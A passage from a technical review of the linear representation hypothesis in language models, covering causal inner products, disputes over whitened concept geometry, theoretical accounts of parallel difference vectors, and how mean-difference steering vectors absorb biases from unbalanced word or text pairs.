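| _ | 5 | 5 | 3 | – | – |

The intended word is not always the most probable. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most probable word at α = 0.4 was "woman", followed by "queen".

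The change in the log odds of "queen" against "king" is αv_W·[g(queen) − g(king)], which does not depend on the context, so using 15 contexts adds nothing to this part of the experiment. The intervention has no side effects on capitalization and language because the vectors are nearly orthogonal, so this result depends on the same evidence as the comparison of directions.

### Near-orthogonality and chance

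The 27 concepts form 351 pairs. Park and colleagues plotted the causal inner product of each pair in a heatmap, and most were close to 0. The exceptions mostly made sense. Verb forms overlapped with each other, and so did language pairs that shared a language. Capitalization overlapped with every language pair except French→Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar capitalization rules, while German capitalizes all nouns.

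The ordinary inner product also made most separable concepts nearly orthogonal in LLaMA-2, which surprised the researchers. The causal inner product did better in some cases, such as word frequency, which had overlapped with many unrelated concepts under the ordinary one. The contrast was clearer in Gemma-2B, a smaller model from Google, where only the causal inner product gave a pattern that matched the concepts' meanings.

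Values near 0 are weak evidence for the theory because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. Their cosines have a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.016 for d = 4,096. Among 351 pairs of random directions, the largest cosine would typically be about 0.05. The theory would lead us to expect a cosine of about 0.02 between male→female and English→French, but so would the assumption that the two directions are random and unrelated. A cosine of 0.15 would be evidence against the theory, even though it looks close to 0 on a colour scale from 0 to 1, because it is more than nine standard deviations from the random mean of 0. A fair test would therefore report the cosines as numbers and compare them with those of directions estimated from shuffled words, using the same number of pairs and the same whitening.

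Park and colleagues also plotted v_W·g(y) against v_Z·g(y) for all 32,000 tokens and found no correlation for male→female and English→French. But this plot only repeats the heatmap's result in another form, because when v_W = Cov(g)⁻¹r_W, and likewise for v_Z, the covariance of the two quantities is r_WᵀCov(g)⁻¹r_Z, which is the causal inner product shown in the heatmap.

Concepts that are not independent can also have nearly orthogonal directions. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports simulations in which models with enough dimensions tended to learn nearly orthogonal directions regardless of how the concepts depended on each other. The overlaps in the heatmap are more informative than the zeros, because random directions would not produce them. But some overlaps result from how the vectors are built, as the language pairs below illustrate.

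### The dispute over whitened geometry

The main published dispute concerns a sequel, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024), which extended the method to categories such as "animal" that have no natural counterfactual pairs. Park and colleagues whitened the unembeddings and estimated one vector per category from the words in it. Adding the animal vector should make animal words more probable without favouring mammals over birds. They proved that the animal vector must then be orthogonal to the difference between the mammal and animal vectors. In Gemma-2B, they found that the corresponding cosines were near 0 for the noun categories of WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific.

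*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a blog post, applied the same code to categories that should not show this structure. One made-up category contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and the plots looked much like those for animals. Words for joy also appeared orthogonal to sadness, although one might expect them to point in opposite directions. A longer version, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found similar patterns in a random, untrained unembedding matrix.

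The longer version also explains why whitening has this effect. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all token vectors exactly orthogonal, and any invented hierarchy would satisfy the theorem. Suppose the tokens a, b and c have orthogonal vectors of length 1. A category containing all three has the vector (a + b + c)/3, and a subcategory containing only a has the vector a. Their difference is (2a − b − c)/3, and its inner product with the category vector is (2 − 1 − 1)/9 = 0. This result doesn't depend on the tokens' names or meanings. Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so the argument holds only approximately for that model.

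One of the researchers behind the 2024 paper replied under the blog post. He agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and pointed to a revised version with three controls:

- **Random parents.** When the researchers replaced the parent category with a random one, the cosines were far from 0. Chance alone therefore does not explain the original result.
- **Shuffled words.** When they assigned the unembeddings to words at random, the cosines stayed near 0. Here the overlap between the word lists is enough, because every mammal word is also in the animal list.
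- **Separate samples.** They then estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so that the mammal sample was no longer a subset of the animal sample. The real cosines stayed near 0, while the shuffled ones moved to about −0.2.

The third control is the most convincing. If words were placed randomly and the vectors were simple averages, a parent with twice as many words as its child would give a cosine of about −0.24, so the shuffled result is close to what sampling alone would produce. The real vectors do not show this shift because animal words share a component, which a different sample of animal words also contains. The reply also noted that the plot of joy and sadness did not include an estimated direction for joy, so it could not show how the two were related.

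The critics' objection therefore holds for the plots and for near-orthogonality in general, but the revised experiments show some structure that depends on meaning. An intervention in the 2024 paper by Park and colleagues gives an idea of how precise this structure is. Adding the plant→animal direction raised the log odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average. It changed the log odds of reptile words against mammal words by only −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation across word pairs was 1.2, so changes of 1 or more were common for individual pairs. The standard deviation would be 0 if the direction were exactly orthogonal to every such pair.

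Word co-occurrence could produce this structure without a mechanism for handling hierarchies. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observe that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. They prove that, under simple assumptions, this alone makes word vectors separate broad categories first and then finer ones. They find the pattern in word2vec, a much simpler method for learning word vectors, and in the unembeddings of Gemma-2B.

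The result also does not hold in every setting. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics* (2026) applied the 2024 estimator to activations on texts about mathematical structures, after whitening the activations themselves. For 120 pairs of a concept and a more general parent concept, it subtracted the parent vector from the child vector and compared the difference with the parent vector. The cosine between them should be 0, but it averaged −0.67 to −0.68 in two models. For unrelated concepts it was −0.70, so in these activations a concept was almost as unrelated to its parent as to a random concept. Orthogonal parent and child vectors of equal length would give −0.71, because the difference includes the negative of the parent vector.

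### Whitening in practice

*Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tested whether the covariance matrix contains useful information about concepts, using 17 models and the same 27 sets of word pairs. It looked for rotations that map concept vectors from one language to another, with and without whitening the vectors first. Whitening with the true covariance did better than using the raw vectors in 50.3% of cases. Whitening with a fake covariance, which had the same variances along random directions, did better in 51.0%. The particular directions in the covariance matrix therefore gave no measurable advantage for this task.

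Another of their findings fits the theory better. In the four models they tested for this, unembedding differences between counterfactual words lay more in the high-variance directions of the vocabulary than differences between random words did. Differences between final-layer activations tended toward the low-variance directions in all 17 models, and in 13 of them more strongly than random directions did. The formula v_W = Cov(g)⁻¹r_W would produce this contrast, because the inverse covariance shrinks the high-variance parts of a vector and enlarges the low-variance parts. The agreement is only qualitative, since Acharya and colleagues did not test whether the formula predicts the individual vectors.

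*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) provides some evidence for whitening. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks each vector into a small number of features. When trained on an unembedding matrix without whitening, it produced features with no coherent meaning. However, whitening could help because it weakens a few dominant directions, which would be useful even if the assumptions about causal separability were wrong.

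### Related languages

Languages are a harder case than gender and capitalization because related languages share words and grammar. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance languages (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese), which form 28 pairs. It also included three non-linguistic concepts. The models were Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B, and the word pairs came from a bilingual dictionary or Google Translate.

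Most language pairs had a recognizable common direction by the same leave-one-out test. The direction was clear for English–French and weaker for Dutch–Swedish. Under the causal inner product, the directions for most pairs with no language in common were nearly orthogonal. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that whitening in a high-dimensional space can produce near-orthogonality by itself, so they focus on the exceptions, which tend to involve related languages. For example, the Italian→Portuguese direction partly separated French from Spanish text.

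Two language pairs can overlap simply because they share a language, even if the languages involved are not similar. The 28 language pairs form 378 combinations of two, and in 168 of these the two pairs share a language. If each language had its own vector of equal length, orthogonal to all the others, English→French and English→German would still have a cosine of 0.5, because both subtract the English vector. Only the other 210 combinations can show whether related languages overlap more than unrelated ones.

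The study also reports that the four languages of a family form the corners of a tetrahedron that is roughly orthogonal to the direction for the whole family. Any four points not in one plane form a tetrahedron, and the critics of the 2024 paper obtained similar shapes from random categories. The Germanic word list contains the words of all four languages, so shared words could also explain the orthogonality, as they did for shuffled words in Gemma-2B.

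Adding a language direction to the embedding shifted the log odds of translated words as expected, and stronger interventions shifted them more. But control over the generated text was limited and depended heavily on the context and on how words split into tokens. The theorems concern the odds of one word against another at a single step, so they do not guarantee control over generated text.

### Concepts without word pairs

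Word pairs can also be ambiguous. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* points out that "king" and "queen" differ in gender but are also different playing cards. Averaging over many pairs reduces this problem if the other pairs don't share the second difference. A more basic limit is that the method requires concepts that a single token can express. No list of word pairs differs only in sycophancy or truthfulness, which are among the concepts people most want to steer. For these, researchers need pairs of whole texts, and they need another way to get the parallel differences that Park and colleagues build into their definition.

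## Why differences between counterfactual texts should be parallel

Two papers derive parallel differences from simplified models of how text arises, instead of building them into a definition. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues) attributes them to the odds of paired words and the kind of solution that gradient descent finds. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) attributes them to the probabilities of different concepts given the context.

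### Matching the odds of paired words

Jiang and colleagues describe each token by a list of binary concepts and assume that no two tokens have the same list, so the token determines the value of every concept. A context fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, and the next word, "king" or "queen", determines gender.

Theorem 3 of Jiang and colleagues is about unembeddings. Suppose that in every context that leaves gender open, the log odds of "king" against "queen" and of "man" against "woman" both equal the overall log odds of male against female. The two unembedding differences then have the same inner product with the embedding of each of these contexts. The differences are therefore equal within the space that these embeddings span, which is stronger than being parallel. Jiang and colleagues justify this assumption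 about log odds for concepts that are independent of each other.

The theorem leaves out the contexts that matter most for gender. A context that fixes the gender gives one word of each pair probability zero, which makes the log odds infinite. If men and women are equally common, the log odds in the remaining contexts are 0, and the differences have no component in the space that the theorem covers. The assumption also goes beyond the data, because it requires the odds between "man" and "woman" to be correct even after a context that fixes royalty, where both words have probability zero in this model.

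An appendix extends the argument to dependent concepts. If gender depends directly on n other concepts, the differences lie in a subspace of at most 2ⁿ dimensions (Theorem 10). With n = 3, they could span up to eight dimensions instead of sharing a single direction.

### The effect of gradient descent

Jiang and colleagues study the training process to cover contexts that fix a concept. If a context fixes the gender as female, "king" should have probability zero. Softmax never outputs exactly zero, so gradient descent keeps lengthening the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen".

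Theorem 4 isolates this part of training. It takes two contexts that fix the concept at 1 and at 0 and leave everything else open, and it holds their embeddings, f₁ and f₀, constant. For each pair of tokens with unembedding difference Δ, the loss is

exp(−Δ·f₁) + exp(Δ·f₀).

As training continues, the direction of Δ approaches the direction that separates f₁ from f₀ by the widest margin. This direction depends on the two embeddings but not on the tokens, so the differences for all pairs become parallel.

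Suppose that f₁ = (1, 0, 0) and f₀ = (0, 1, 0), and that two word pairs start with opposite differences, (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). Gradient descent on Δ with small steps turns them into (s, −s, 1) and (s, −s, −1), where s = ln(1 + t) and t is the number of steps times the learning rate. The cosine between them rises from −1 to 0.96 at t = 147 and 0.99 at t = 22,000, because the shared part (s, −s, 0) slowly grows while the third coordinates stay at 1 and −1.

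In Theorem 5, the embeddings can change too. If all the vectors start out orthogonal, and lengths are equal among the unembedding differences and among the embeddings, Δ also becomes parallel to f₁ − f₀, so the reading and steering directions are the same. The loss alone does not require this, so the result is a concrete example of Marconato and colleagues' suggestion that the training algorithm may make some equivalent models more likely than others.

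These theorems greatly simplify training. They treat one concept at a time, use an exponential loss on differences, and follow gradient descent for an unlimited number of steps. They also give each context and token its own freely adjustable vector, with no transformer to compute it. Jiang and colleagues defend the choice of subproblem by arguing that near-zero probabilities require the longest differences and so should largely determine the direction of the differences.

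They also show how concepts can interfere. When a model with three concepts learns only from contexts that fix the first two, the differences for the second concept are parallel among tokens with the same value of the first, but point in another direction for tokens with the other value. Training on more varied contexts removes this dependence.

### Simulations and LLaMA-2

Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data. They drew random dependency graphs over the concepts, hid some of the concept values, and trained vectors to predict all the values. The table gives the average cosines between difference vectors for the same concept.

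| Setting | Among unembedding differences | Among embedding differences | Between the two kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 concepts, complete data | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| 7 concepts, complete data | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
| 10 concepts, some contexts missing | 0.974 | 0.946 | 0.959 |
| 10 concepts, some contexts and tokens missing | 0.951 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
| 12 concepts, some contexts and tokens missing | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.696 |

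The last two rows are the most relevant to language, because no vocabulary has a word for every combination of concepts. In these settings, alignment fell most for the embedding differences, which correspond to differences between texts. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may have needed more training, or that the missing combinations created further zero probabilities that reduced the alignment.

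The experiments on LLaMA-2 7B compared differences between texts with differences between words. For translated sentences from books, the average embedding difference between French and Spanish aligned better with the French→Spanish word direction than with unrelated concepts. Another experiment used Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences that differ in one or two words, such as "wide" and "narrow". The cosine between the embedding difference and the unembedding difference averaged 0.042 for matching pairs and 0.011 for non-matching ones. Even the highest matching value, 0.161, corresponds to an angle of 81 degrees. There is some alignment, but it is far below the cosine of 1 in Theorem 5.

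Parallel differences can also arise in simpler models of words. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* assumes that the attributes of two words determine how often they occur together. If the attributes are binary, the words lie at the corners of a hypercube, and all edges that change the same attribute are parallel. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) reports that geometric structure in word vectors persists through large changes to co-occurrence statistics, because many words produce it together. This may help explain why differences can be parallel in real vocabularies even though some words are missing.

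### Embeddings as log probabilities of concepts

Liu and colleagues do not rely on gradient descent. In their model, concepts can take any finite number of values and can influence each other in any way. A configuration c, a complete list of concept values, generates both the context x and the next token y. Once c is known, the context provides no further information about the next token, so c must include everything in the context that affects that token, including the spelling of a name the text is about to repeat.

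The derivation starts from Bayes' rule, which gives for every configuration

log p(y | x) = log p(c | x) + log p(y | c) − log p(c | x, y).

Liu and colleagues average this equation over configurations with the weights p(c | y) and subtract the same equation for a reference token y₀. The left side becomes f(x)·[g(y) − g(y₀)]. They repeat this for d tokens and solve for f(x), as in the proof of linear identifiability. The result is their Theorem 3.1:

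f(x) = Aℓ(x) + b − r(x), with A = (Dᵀ)⁻¹L.

- ℓ(x) lists log p(c | x) for every configuration. These are the log posteriors, the logarithms of the probabilities of the configurations after reading x.
- The columns of D are the d unembedding differences, which the diversity condition makes independent.
- L has one row for each of the d tokens and one column for each configuration, with entries p(c | yⱼ) − p(c | y₀). It is unrelated to the matrix L that connected two models earlier.
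- b is a constant vector, and r(x) is a remainder that comes from the terms log p(c | x, y).

If the remainder is negligible, the embedding is a linear function of the log posteriors. The derivation covers only the final activation, and Liu and colleagues leave the middle layers as an open problem.

### Concepts with two values and with more

Corollary 4.2 of the paper applies this formula to counterfactual texts. If a context almost determines the configuration, Liu and colleagues approximate each log posterior by the log probability of the gender plus the log probability of all the other concepts. Two texts that differ only in gender then have a difference vector of

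f(x₁) − f(x₀) ≈ u_m a_m + u_f a_f.

Here u_m and u_f are the changes in the log probabilities of male and female. The vector a_m is the sum of the columns of A for male configurations, and a_f is the sum for female ones.

Each row of L is the difference between two probability distributions, so it sums to zero. The columns of A therefore add up to the zero vector, which means that a_m = −a_f. Substituting this gives

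f(x₁) − f(x₀) ≈ (u_f − u_m) a_f.

The number in brackets is the change in the log odds of female against male. The difference vectors of all gender pairs therefore have the same direction, a_f, and vary only in length. A pair that moves the probability of female from 1% to 99% changes the log odds by 9.2, while a pair that moves it from 20% to 80% changes them by 2.8. The clearer pair's difference vector is 3.3 times as long, so it has more influence when the vectors are averaged.

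A concept with k values has k such vectors. They still add up to zero, so they span at most k − 1 dimensions. For example, if a language concept has the values English, French and German, and its vectors have equal lengths and lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, then the English→French and English→German differences are 60 degrees apart.

Even two English→French pairs may not have parallel difference vectors, because language, unlike a binary concept, has other values whose probabilities can also change. In one pair, the probabilities of English, French and German change from (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) to (0.01, 0.98, 0.01). In another, the English text could also be German, such as "arm, hand, finger", so the probabilities start at (0.90, 0.01, 0.09) and end at the same values. The second pair therefore also lowers the log probability of German, which turns its difference vector 16 degrees away from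 the first.

The corollary has a weak step, because a small change in a probability near zero can change its logarithm a lot. If changing the gender in a text also raises the probability that the text is formal from 0.001 to 0.003, the probability rises by only 0.002, but its logarithm rises by 1.1. The proof treats such changes as vanishing. For the differences to be exactly parallel, even the unlikely values of the other concepts must be equally improbable for both texts.

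### Conditions on the remainder

Liu and colleagues use three conditions to make the remainder negligible. One of these, approximate invertibility, requires the most probable configuration, given the context and the next token, to have probability 1 − ε, with ε close to 0. This is hard to satisfy when there are many concepts. If a reader could infer each of 100 concepts independently with 99% certainty, the probability of getting all of them right would be only 37%. Longer texts come closer to meeting the condition, but Liu and colleagues note that a speaker's intent may never appear in the text.

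The total-variation condition limits how much a single token can reveal about the configuration. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, and ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. The distance between p(c | yⱼ) and p(c | y₀) must be much smaller than 1/|log ε|, which is 0.22 for ε = 0.01. Liu and colleagues argue that each token depends on only a few concepts, while each concept affects many tokens. This is plausible for "the" and "of". But "he" and "she" usually imply different genders, so the distance between their distributions is close to 1. The theorem also requires enough different tokens to span the whole space.

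The coverage condition is the least plausible. It requires log p(c | x, yⱼ) and log p(c | x, y₀) to differ by at most δ for every configuration, and the theorem needs δ to approach 0. By Bayes' rule, this difference equals

log [p(yⱼ | c) / p(y₀ | c)] − log [p(yⱼ | x) / p(y₀ | x)].

The second term is the same for all configurations. If the whole expression is close to 0 for every c, the odds of the two tokens must be almost the same for every configuration, so choosing "she" instead of "he" could reveal almost nothing about gender. A more informative context does not help, because the first term does not depend on the context. Taken literally, the condition would make the embeddings of all contexts nearly identical.

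The difficulty appears in a model with one concept and two words. Suppose texts about men and women are equally common. The next word is "he" with probability 0.9 in texts about men and 0.1 in texts about women, and otherwise it is "she". Then L has the single row (0.8, −0.8), b is 0, and the linear term in the theorem is 0.8 times the log odds of male against female.

| Probability that the text is about a man | Linear term | Actual log odds of "he" against "she" | Remainder |
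|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.76 | 1.52 | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | 3.68 | 2.11 | 1.57 |
| 0.999 | 5.53 | 2.19 | 3.34 |
| 0.9999 | 7.37 | 2.20 | 5.17 |

The actual log odds level off at 2.20, because even a text certainly about a man continues with "she" one time in ten. The linear term keeps growing, so the approximation gets worse as the context becomes more informative. Less informative words reduce the remainder, but they also reduce the log odds. If the probability of "he" is 0.51 in a text about a man and 0.49 in a text about a woman, a text with a 0.999 probability of being about a man has a linear term of 0.14 but actual log odds of only 0.04.

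Liu and colleagues checked their conditions by training a probe for each of Park and colleagues' 27 concepts and scaling the 27 probabilities to add up to 1. They report that total variation distance times |log ε| was at most 0.086, which they consider small. But the theorem requires ε to be close to 0, and they estimated it at 0.747, which makes |log ε| small. With ε = 0.01 and the same distances, the largest product would be 1.35. The check also treats 27 separate concepts as if they were competing values of one concept.

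Differences can be parallel even without this approximation. Suppose each context fully determines its configuration. The log odds of any two tokens then depend only on the concepts. If changing the gender shifts the log odds of each token pair by an amount that doesn't depend on the other concepts, solving for the embeddings gives the same difference vector for every gender pair. The differences for a concept with k values again span at most k − 1 dimensions.

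This simpler condition fails when concepts interact. Changing a patient from a man to a woman raises the odds of "pregnant" against "tired" considerably if the patient is 30, but hardly at all if the patient is 80. The odds of "she" against "he" rise at both ages, so the difference vectors for the two ages cannot be parallel. How often this happens depends on the language and the concept, so whether differences are close to parallel is an empirical question.

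### Difference vectors and probe weights

Liu and colleagues first tested their theory in simulations with binary concepts. A small network predicted one hidden variable from the others, and a linear classifier then tried to recover the concepts from the network's representation. With three concepts, accuracy improved as the number of observed variables grew. With four to eight concepts, the results held for both sparse and dense dependence graphs. These results show that the concepts were linearly separable, but not that the representation was linear in the log posteriors, because in the example of "he" and "she" a classifier could work perfectly despite a large remainder.

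The main test on language models uses Corollary 4.3, which states that a linear probe for a concept should have an inner product of about 1 with the concept's difference vector. Liu and colleagues computed a difference vector for each of the 27 concepts and trained a logistic regression probe on the same word pairs. They scaled the vectors to length 1 and took the inner product of every difference vector with every probe. In LLaMA-2, Pythia, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeek-R1 models, the 27-by-27 matrix of inner products resembled the identity matrix, with its largest values on the diagonal.

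Much of this pattern would appear even without meaningful concepts. Suppose 50 random word pairs have difference vectors of equal length that are orthogonal to each other and to everything the paired words have in common. The maximum-margin probe weights all 50 differences equally, so it points along their mean. The diagonal entry is then 1, although no two differences are parallel. The off-diagonal entries would also be small, because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal.

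Scaling the vectors also turns each diagonal entry into the cosine between a reading direction and a steering direction. In Model 1 this cosine is 0.71 for gender, even though the model represents gender perfectly linearly. A diagonal entry below 1 would therefore not count against the theory.

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues addressed the reuse of word pairs by computing the difference vectors from half of the pairs and training the probes on the other half. The diagonal pattern remained across different random splits. They also trained probes with randomly permuted labels to measure the alignment that chance alone would produce. They found similar results in Pythia models for eight new sets of pairs, including "authentic"/"fake" and "dangerous"/"harmless".

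The split is a good control because two halves of a set of random pairs would not share a direction. It shows that the pairs for a concept have something in common, but not that their individual differences are nearly parallel. For example, if any two differences have a cosine of only 0.2 (an angle of 78 degrees) and are otherwise unrelated, the means of two separate groups of 25 pairs will still have a cosine of 0.86. The distinction matters for steering, since *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering worked better on datasets whose individual differences agreed more closely with their mean.

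### Correlations with sparse autoencoders

Liu and colleagues also used the theory to evaluate sparse autoencoders. If the embedding is a linear mixture of log posteriors, a feature that captures one concept should correlate with the probability of that concept. They estimated this probability with a probe trained on counterfactual pairs and searched each autoencoder's 32,768 features for the best match. In Pythia-2.8B, the average correlation over the 27 concepts ranged from 0.704 to 0.771 across four types of autoencoder. Their own variant, which allows for dependence between concepts, had the highest average. Every average was below 0.8 in all three Pythia models they tested.

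The correlations vary widely between concepts, which the averages don't show. For the best autoencoder, the correlation was 0.506 for thing→part and 0.640 for male→female. It reached 0.995 for pronoun→possessive, but this concept has only four word pairs, and a search through thousands of features can easily find a close match to so few words by chance. The low correlations are also hard to interpret, because a problem with the autoencoder, the probe or the theory itself could cause them.

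Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, restate the theorem for the log posteriors of individual concepts, again assuming that the context leaves almost no doubt about them. They then train a network to separate the mixture. On Pythia, Gemma-3 and Qwen3 models, their best version reached correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for ordinary sparse autoencoders. They acknowledge that many sets of components could produce the same embeddings, and choose among them by assuming that only a few concepts are active in any context.

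## What the average difference over pairs recovers

The results so far explain why pairs that differ in a single concept can have parallel difference vectors. Real pairs usually differ in other ways too, so researchers average over many pairs, hoping the other differences cancel. If the linear representation hypothesis z = Ac holds, we can work out which of these differences cancel.

### Signal, bias and noise

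Let δᵢ list how much each concept changes between the two texts of pair i, and let a₁, a₂ and so on be the columns of A. The column a₁ is the steering direction for the target concept, and the difference vector of the pair is Aδᵢ. Let mⱼ be the average change in concept j over all the pairs that the same procedure could produce. The mean of n difference vectors is then

v = m₁a₁ + (m₂a₂ + m₃a₃ + …) + e.

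The first term is the signal and the bracketed term is a bias. The noise e comes from having only n pairs, and its typical length shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The bias does not depend on n, and because the columns are independent, it is zero only if every other concept changes by zero on average. If z = Ac holds only approximately, each difference vector also contains a remainder, and the average remainder is a further bias.

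In the running example, suppose that every pair raises gender by one unit and formality rises by half a unit on average. With enough pairs, the mean difference approaches (1, 0) + 0.5(1, 1) = (1.5, 0.5), which is about 18 degrees from the steering direction for gender. Adding more pairs of the same kind makes the estimate of this vector more precise but does not correct its direction. The next table gives the result for the three equivalent models introduced earlier.

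| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, clean pairs | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Mean difference, biased pairs | (1.5, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | (15, 0.5) |
| Angle between the two | 18° | 27° | 2° |
| Formality added per unit of gender | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The angle differs between the models even though the biased vector has the same effect in all three. The ratio of the unwanted change to the wanted one, here 0.5, measures the bias better because it does not depend on the model's coordinates.

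Unsystematic differences are much less harmful. Suppose formality rises in some pairs and falls in others, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one unit. The typical error in formality is then 0.5 units with 4 pairs and 0.05 units with 400. If the pairs instead raised formality by half a unit on average, even an unlimited number of them would leave an error of 0.5 units, the same as 4 pairs with unsystematic differences.

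### In what sense the mean is optimal

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that the mean difference is the best steering vector by one criterion. They looked for the constant v that brings the activation on each negative text as close as possible to the activation on its positive partner. For a difference vector Δ, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

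E‖Δ − v‖² = E‖Δ − E[Δ]‖² + ‖E[Δ] − v‖².

Only the second part depends on v, and it is zero when v is the mean difference. The theorem holds for any distribution of pairs with finite means, including biased ones. For the pairs that also raise formality, the optimal vector is (1.5, 0.5), because under this criterion, the rise in formality is part of the change to reproduce. Im and Li note that the result depends on the quality of the dataset.

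They also compared the mean difference with three alternatives on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model: the first principal component of the difference vectors, the first principal component of the activations, and the weight vector of a classifier. The mean difference gave the highest average probability of the target answer for all seven behaviours. For accepting correction by humans, it reached 86%, compared with 64% for each of the principal components and 79% for the classifier.

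The decomposition may explain part of this. Principal component analysis finds the direction of greatest variation, normally after subtracting the mean. If every pair raises gender by exactly one unit while formality goes up and down, the difference vectors vary only along (1, 1), so the first principal component is the steering direction for formality. The classifier has a different problem, since its weights estimate a reading direction.

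### Pairs and unpaired class means

The mean of the differences over pairs equals the difference between the two class means, so shuffling which texts are paired within a dataset leaves the steering vector unchanged. Pairs still help because writing each text in two versions gives both classes the same mix of topics, styles and levels of formality. Two separately collected sets of texts usually lack this balance.

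Suppose texts about men are one unit less formal on average than texts about women. The difference between the class means is then (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1). This vector is orthogonal to the correct steering direction, but adding it still raises gender by one unit and also lowers formality by one unit. Even without such an imbalance, unpaired sets are noisier than pairs. If formality has a standard deviation of 2 units, the difference between the means of two independent samples of 100 texts each has a typical error of 0.28 units of formality, while pairs that keep formality fixed have no such error.

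In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a bias of this kind. They used ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark with concepts such as words related to fishing, and sorted the example instructions into five topics. One dataset kept the natural mix of topics, and a second of equal size drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic. For each concept, they subtracted the average of all the class means from the mean of the target class. With the skewed data, the resulting vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so the topic accounted for 72% of its squared length. The steering score, which combines concept expression, relevance and fluency, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583, which suggests that the topic caused most of the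 loss.

This repair subtracts the vector's orthogonal projection onto the unwanted direction, which gives the right answer only if that direction is orthogonal to the target's steering direction. In the running example, removing the formality direction (1, 1) from the biased vector (1.5, 0.5) leaves (0.5, −0.5). Adding this vector lowers formality by half a unit, so the repair only reverses the sign of the error. The correct repair subtracts 0.5(1, 1), which requires knowing how much formality changed.

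Xenos and colleagues also proposed a method that does not need topic labels. It keeps only the directions in which the target class varies more than the other classes do. On the skewed data, its vector had a cosine of only 0.071 with the topic direction and scored 0.543. However, if an unwanted feature varies only within the target class, the method keeps it as part of the concept.

Written pairs can be unbalanced too. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives the example of an age direction for an image generator, which also changes gender if most of the old people in the prompts are men. The language model that wrote the pairs was therefore asked for a balanced set.

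### Concepts from filtered datasets

Rajendran and colleagues studied how to identify concepts from datasets instead of pairs. In their framework, an unknown function turns a hidden vector z into an observation such as a text or an image. A concept is a vector a, and its value for an observation is the inner product a·z, so a is a reading direction. The hidden vectors of observations with value b lie on the flat surface a·z = b, called an affine subspace. More complex concepts combine several of these vectors a.

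Filtering produces a concept-conditional dataset. To collect images of dark red objects, for example, someone could start with images of all kinds and keep those that look dark red. Because these judgments are imprecise, the theory adds normally distributed noise with variance σ² to the concept's value before filtering. Filtering does not hold the other concepts fixed, so if red objects are often fruit, the filtered dataset will contain a lot of fruit.

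Theorem 1 of the paper states that n concepts are identifiable from one unfiltered dataset and a number of filtered ones under these conditions:

- The function from hidden vectors to observations is differentiable and never maps two vectors to the same observation.
- The n concept vectors are linearly independent.
- For any two concepts, at least one dataset is filtered for the first but not for the second.
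- The combinations of concepts and their values vary enough between the datasets.

The last condition requires at least n + 1 filtered datasets, so the theorem requires n + 2 datasets including the unfiltered one, and this number is usually sufficient. For gender and formality, the four datasets could be an unfiltered one, one filtered for gender, one for formality and one for both. Nobody has to label which concepts each dataset was filtered for. The theorem recovers the value of each concept up to order, scale and a constant shift, but nothing about the rest of the hidden vector. Most earlier results in causal representation learning are for recovering every hidden variable, and they require about as many datasets as there are variables. With 1,000 hidden variables and five concepts, the theorem requires seven datasets instead of about 1,000.

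The case of a single concept shows why this works. Take two datasets filtered for gender at the values b₁ and b₀, with densities p₁ and p₀. The density of the unfiltered data appears in both, so it cancels in their ratio, as do the quadratic terms of the normal distribution:

log [p₁(z) / p₀(z)] = (b₁ − b₀)(a·z)/σ² + constant.

An ideal classifier that distinguishes the two datasets would learn this ratio and therefore the value of the concept, up to scale and shift. This holds regardless of how gender correlates with other concepts in the unfiltered data.

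The difference between the means of the two datasets is less robust. If the hidden vectors are normally distributed with covariance matrix Σ, this difference is proportional to Σa, and so to the sum of A's columns, each weighted by the covariance between its concept and the target. For example, if gender and formality were normal variables with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the difference would be a multiple of (1.5, 0.5), the same biased vector as before. Filtered data can therefore identify the reading direction even when the difference between their means gives the wrong steering direction.

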